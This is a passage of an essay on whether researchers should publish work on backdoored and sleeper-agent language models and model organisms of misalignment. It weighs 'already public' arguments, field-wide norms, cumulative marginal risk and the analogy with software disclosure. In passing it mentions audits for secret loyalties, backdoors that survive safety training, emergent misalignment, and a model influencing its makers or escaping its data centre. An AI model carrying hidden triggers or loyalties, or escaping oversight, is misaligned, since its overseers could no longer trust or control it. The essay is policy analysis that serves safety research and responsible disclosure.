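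The author guesses that auditors could probably catch a secret loyalty today just by questioning the model. *AuditBench*, published the following month, gives some reason to doubt this, since conversation alone succeeded in about a third of audits across all the behaviours. Its red team also didn't have to beat a particular auditor. Forethought asks what happens when attackers can rehearse against the actual audit, and suggests that companies may have to keep some audit details secret if rehearsal gives attackers a large advantage.

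## Is "it was already public" a good reason to publish?

Researchers who publish an attack often say that attackers already know about it. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how posts on public websites can influence the answers of AI search engines, is a recent example. The researchers concede that a manipulator could use their methods, but argue that companies already sell this kind of manipulation, that defenders need the measurements to decide what to fix first, and that nobody could judge how serious the problem was without measuring it. They still withhold the templates they used to generate content.

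The argument is strongest as a comparison of what attackers and defenders each lose when a paper is withheld. If nearly every attacker who could use a technique already has it, withholding the paper takes almost nothing from them. Defenders lose more, because fewer of them will have gone looking for the technique. An attacker has a reason to search the literature for a method that works, while a company that downloads a model has many other concerns and may act only when somebody shows that the threat applies to models like its own.

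Security researchers have long favoured open research on tools that people can use for good or harm. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) describes this support as overwhelming. They favour it partly because the same tools protect dissidents and journalists, and partly because studying a harm teaches people how to reduce it. Few people need a hidden trigger for their own protection, so the case for open research on backdoors depends on what defenders learn.

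But defenders can read public work too. If a technique is so well known that describing it again can't help an attacker, the author has to explain what the paper offers defenders beyond that description.

### What the 2023 proposal says about misuse

*Model Organisms of Misalignment*, the alignment field's own case for building misbehaving models, argues that hardly any evidence existed and that people needed it soon. This is almost the reverse of justifying the work by pointing to earlier literature. The team at Anthropic wanted demonstrations strong enough to support large requests to companies and governments, such as pausing the growth of models or giving up a more capable training method for a safer one. They hoped for a scientific consensus about AI risk like the one about ozone damage that led to the Montreal Protocol. They also thought the research would be useful whatever it found,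 because failing to make misaligned models would be good news.

The proposal considers only the harm that the models themselves might do. It says they were too weak to do serious damage, that the team would fine-tune existing models rather than pre-train new ones, and that starting early with small models keeps the danger low. It also says that as long as nobody releases the models publicly, the remaining risk is that a model influences its makers directly or breaks out of its data centre. But a reader can copy the published method without having the models' weights.

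One passing remark does bear on misuse. The proposal says that a new demonstration can take just a day, given the right idea. If so, the idea is the scarce part, and a paper passes it on. (The team presumably meant a day for someone with their own skills and equipment, so a novice might need months.)

The team may have considered backdoor techniques common knowledge, which they largely were by 2023, but they didn't say so. They wrote that the objections to their programme would be worth revisiting once the research had progressed, and it has progressed a lot since then.

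### A rule for the whole field

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that the knowledge is already public or soon will be. They want authors to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

Suppose two groups have found the same method, and each knows the other is about to publish. Each can truthfully say its own paper will make no difference. Both publish, and attackers get a method they wouldn't have had if both had held back.

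An author could reply that *BadNets* has been public since 2017 and nobody can withdraw it. Under a rule that ignored this, authors would withhold useful results to protect information that is already public. This argument seems right when the technique is the same. It is less convincing when the new paper goes a little further than the old ones, because a rule for the whole field has to cover everyone's small advances.

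A single author also can't change what a whole field publishes. If the others publish anyway, the cautious author has given up a paper for nothing. Conferences have more influence because they decide which papers to accept. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) compares the 2026 ethics requirements of six security conferences, all of which reserve the right to reject papers that don't comply. USENIX Security requires authors to weigh the harms and benefits for everyone affected, and to list either their mitigations or the risks they have left unmitigated. Only two of the six conferences mention misuse, and neither unconditionally requires authors to address it.

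Happe and Cito also audited 54 papers that present AI agents for carrying out cyberattacks, most of them written before these requirements. Of these papers, 57% acknowledged the potential for misuse, but only 15% reported a concrete mitigation. Two said that future models would make the agent easier to abuse. An attack agent is more directly usable than a model organism, because anyone who obtains it can use it against a new target. Even so, the audit suggests that authors who set their own rules tend to acknowledge the danger and publish without reporting a concrete mitigation.

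*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes, for alignment research in particular, that the evidence for a claim should be open even if the details that would help someone misuse it are not. Drug companies do something similar when they publish trial protocols and side effects but not how to make the drug. The paper's four-level disclosure scale includes full publication, publication with parts removed, and delayed release.

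An author could follow this rule without settling how much attackers already know, but it suits persistence results badly. The most useful thing an attacker could learn from the sleeper-agent paper was that the behaviour survived safety training, and under the proposal, researchers should publish that sort of evidence.

### Ten small steps

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, describe a related problem with open-weight models. A developer compares a new model with those already available and finds that it adds little risk. The next developer makes the same comparison, but with the first model now included in the baseline. Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope and warn that it could lead to exponential growth in the total risk. Like a published paper, an open-weight model can't be recalled once people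 have downloaded it, so they worry more about open weights than about closed models, which a provider can withdraw.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a capable team starts with a 5% chance of carrying out some attack. Ten papers come out one after another, and each adds 3 percentage points to that chance. The field treats any increase below 5 points as too small to matter.

| Paper (all figures invented) | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Added by this paper | Added since the start |
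|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 8% | 3 points | 3 points |
| 2nd | 8% | 11% | 3 points | 6 points |
| 5th | 17% | 20% | 3 points | 15 points |
| 10th | 32% | 35% | 3 points | 30 points |

All ten papers pass when the field compares each one with what was public the day before, but together they raise the attack's chance of success from 5% to 35%. The second paper would already have failed if the field had measured the increase from the original 5%.

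The problem is the threshold, which lets an author round a 3-point contribution down to zero. Ten such contributions add up to 30 points, but if all ten authors round down, none of them weighs the increase against the benefits of publishing. Authors who count the 3 points can make that comparison. If each paper also helped defenders enough to take 2 points off the attacker's chance, the team would end at 15%, and the field could ask whether the ten papers had been worth that.

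Careful counting can still go wrong when papers overlap. Suppose the ten papers come in five pairs, and both papers in a pair contain the same know-how, worth 6 points. Each author knows that a rival is about to publish it and correctly estimates that their own paper will have no effect. The ten estimates add up to zero, but the attacker still ends at 35%. Asking what the whole field should do would account for this combined effect.

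Or suppose each paper supplies one part of a method that works only when complete. The first nine add nothing and the tenth adds all 30 points, although its author did no more than the others. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging a strand of research by the models and methods it is likely to produce, so that authors are not reassured by a weakness that somebody else will soon fix. Something like this has happened with emergent misalignment, where later experiments needed far less bad data than earlier ones to produce some misbehaviour.

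The worry about a rising baseline has two reasonable replies. First, a fixed baseline needs a date, and the choice of date largely decides which papers get the blame. If the baseline is set at 2016, a new paper that adds little also gets the blame for *BadNets* and everything since. Second, defences improve over the years too, so an attacker's chance of success can fall as well as rise.

Raman and colleagues would treat a small increase in risk as a reason to investigate further. They don't want to treat every detectable increase as intolerable, partly because that would discourage developers from measuring carefully. But commenting on the marginal-risk method of Kapoor and colleagues, they say that existing unmitigated risk in some area isn't a sufficient reason to be equally lax about models.

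### What a paper adds to a familiar technique

Information can be public without being widely known. By the end of 2023, an attacker could have read at least 40 papers on poisoning language models, but the papers used different models, measures and definitions. A clear paper from a well-known laboratory, with an experiment on a widely used kind of chat assistant, saves an attacker the trouble of finding the others and deciding which to believe. An attacker's q may therefore be much lower than the chance that the knowledge had already been published. Shevlane and Dafoe also point out that even a paper without code or tools often leads other people to make its findings easy to apply.

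*Model Organisms of Misalignment* makes attracting attention an aim, so alignment researchers can't easily deny that they want it. A demonstration that could persuade a government to ask for a pause could also persuade a potential attacker who had dismissed backdoors as a laboratory curiosity to take them seriously. A paper can change a debate without containing a new technique, so the lack of one doesn't show that attackers learned nothing.

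This objection can also apply to papers that hardly anyone would want to suppress. For example, the literature review by Fendley and colleagues contains no new attack, but it makes 65 papers far easier to use. Attention to backdoors may also help attackers only a little, since they still need access to a model or its data. Clarity and attention should therefore count against publishing a paper, but probably not enough to justify withholding most papers on planted behaviour.

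### The comparison with software flaws

In computer security, people who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker first and the public later. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how AI researchers borrowed this practice, and the arguments for it, in 2019.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible text. It withheld the weights of the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. It then released the model in stages, calling this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security.

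OpenAI's critics also drew arguments from computer security. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first objected that models like GPT-2 weren't dangerous. When his own team published a language model in full, he said that such models were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness. Two master's students at Brown University built and released a copy of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, noted that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw.

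The copy showed that capable people could reproduce GPT-2 once OpenAI had described it, but not that they would have thought of it themselves. If an attacker can build something only after reading a paper about it, publishing that paper helped them.

A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news so that others could study and learn to detect it. Grover is probably the closest precedent for a model organism in that debate. The team defended the work by arguing that malicious people would easily build their own, that knowing about an attack helps people prepare for it, and that secrecy doesn't work. Grover turned out to be useful for detecting its own articles. But when the team removed the articles the detector caught, the rest were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them.

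These arguments work well for software. The maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding a flaw themselves, because there are always more flaws to find and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery.

The arguments for publishing security flaws apply poorly to door locks. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only full fix was to replace each building's whole lock system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

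Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be hard to defend against mainly because much of it exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. Backdoors in language models exploit the training process, which a developer can change more easily than the public can change its habits. A handful of companies also train the most widely used models, so a better data filter at one of them protects many people.

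But researchers had no patch to offer with the sleeper-agent result, which applied to a method of training and not to one company's product. A month's delay would have been pointless because no single maker could have used the time to write a fix. Each suspect model needs its own investigation, so one update could not repair them all. The comparison with software is therefore a much better argument for publishing a way past one company's data filter, after the company has had time to repair it, than for publishing a general method for making backdoors last.

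### Marginal risk in practice

Policy on AI models has nevertheless moved towards judging each release by the risk it adds. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that people should assess the risks of openness relative to existing alternatives, such as closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk in much the same way.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a procedure for developers. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety and governance, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models and so has a stake in the rules. Developers compare a new model with existing tools and with the best closed models. A model that exceeds the closed models gets the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued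 monitoring. One that equals them gets standardised tests, and one well below them gets a simpler evaluation.

Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. Tse and colleagues also leave loss of control and risks to society as a whole off their framework's list because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes these risks worse. They promise to add them if such evidence appears.

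This baseline rises as the best closed models improve. A model well below them today gets light treatment even if it would have led the field two years ago. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases can add up over successive releases, and they ask developers to review the trend periodically. They also keep some fixed limits, and a model that crosses one can't be released, whatever else is available. The field has no equivalent for papers, and would need one if it judged them by their marginal uplift.

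The framework also considers whether skilled people can share their work with less skilled ones. An ordinary user doesn't need the skill to strip a model's safeguards, because a professional team can do it once and share the result. A capable team could similarly turn a paper into a tool that any novice could run. In the invented example used earlier to explain uplift, a novice gained only 1.5 percentage points because few novices could apply what they had read. With such a tool, the gain would approach the full 30 points, and an estimate made on the day of publication would have missed nearly all of it.
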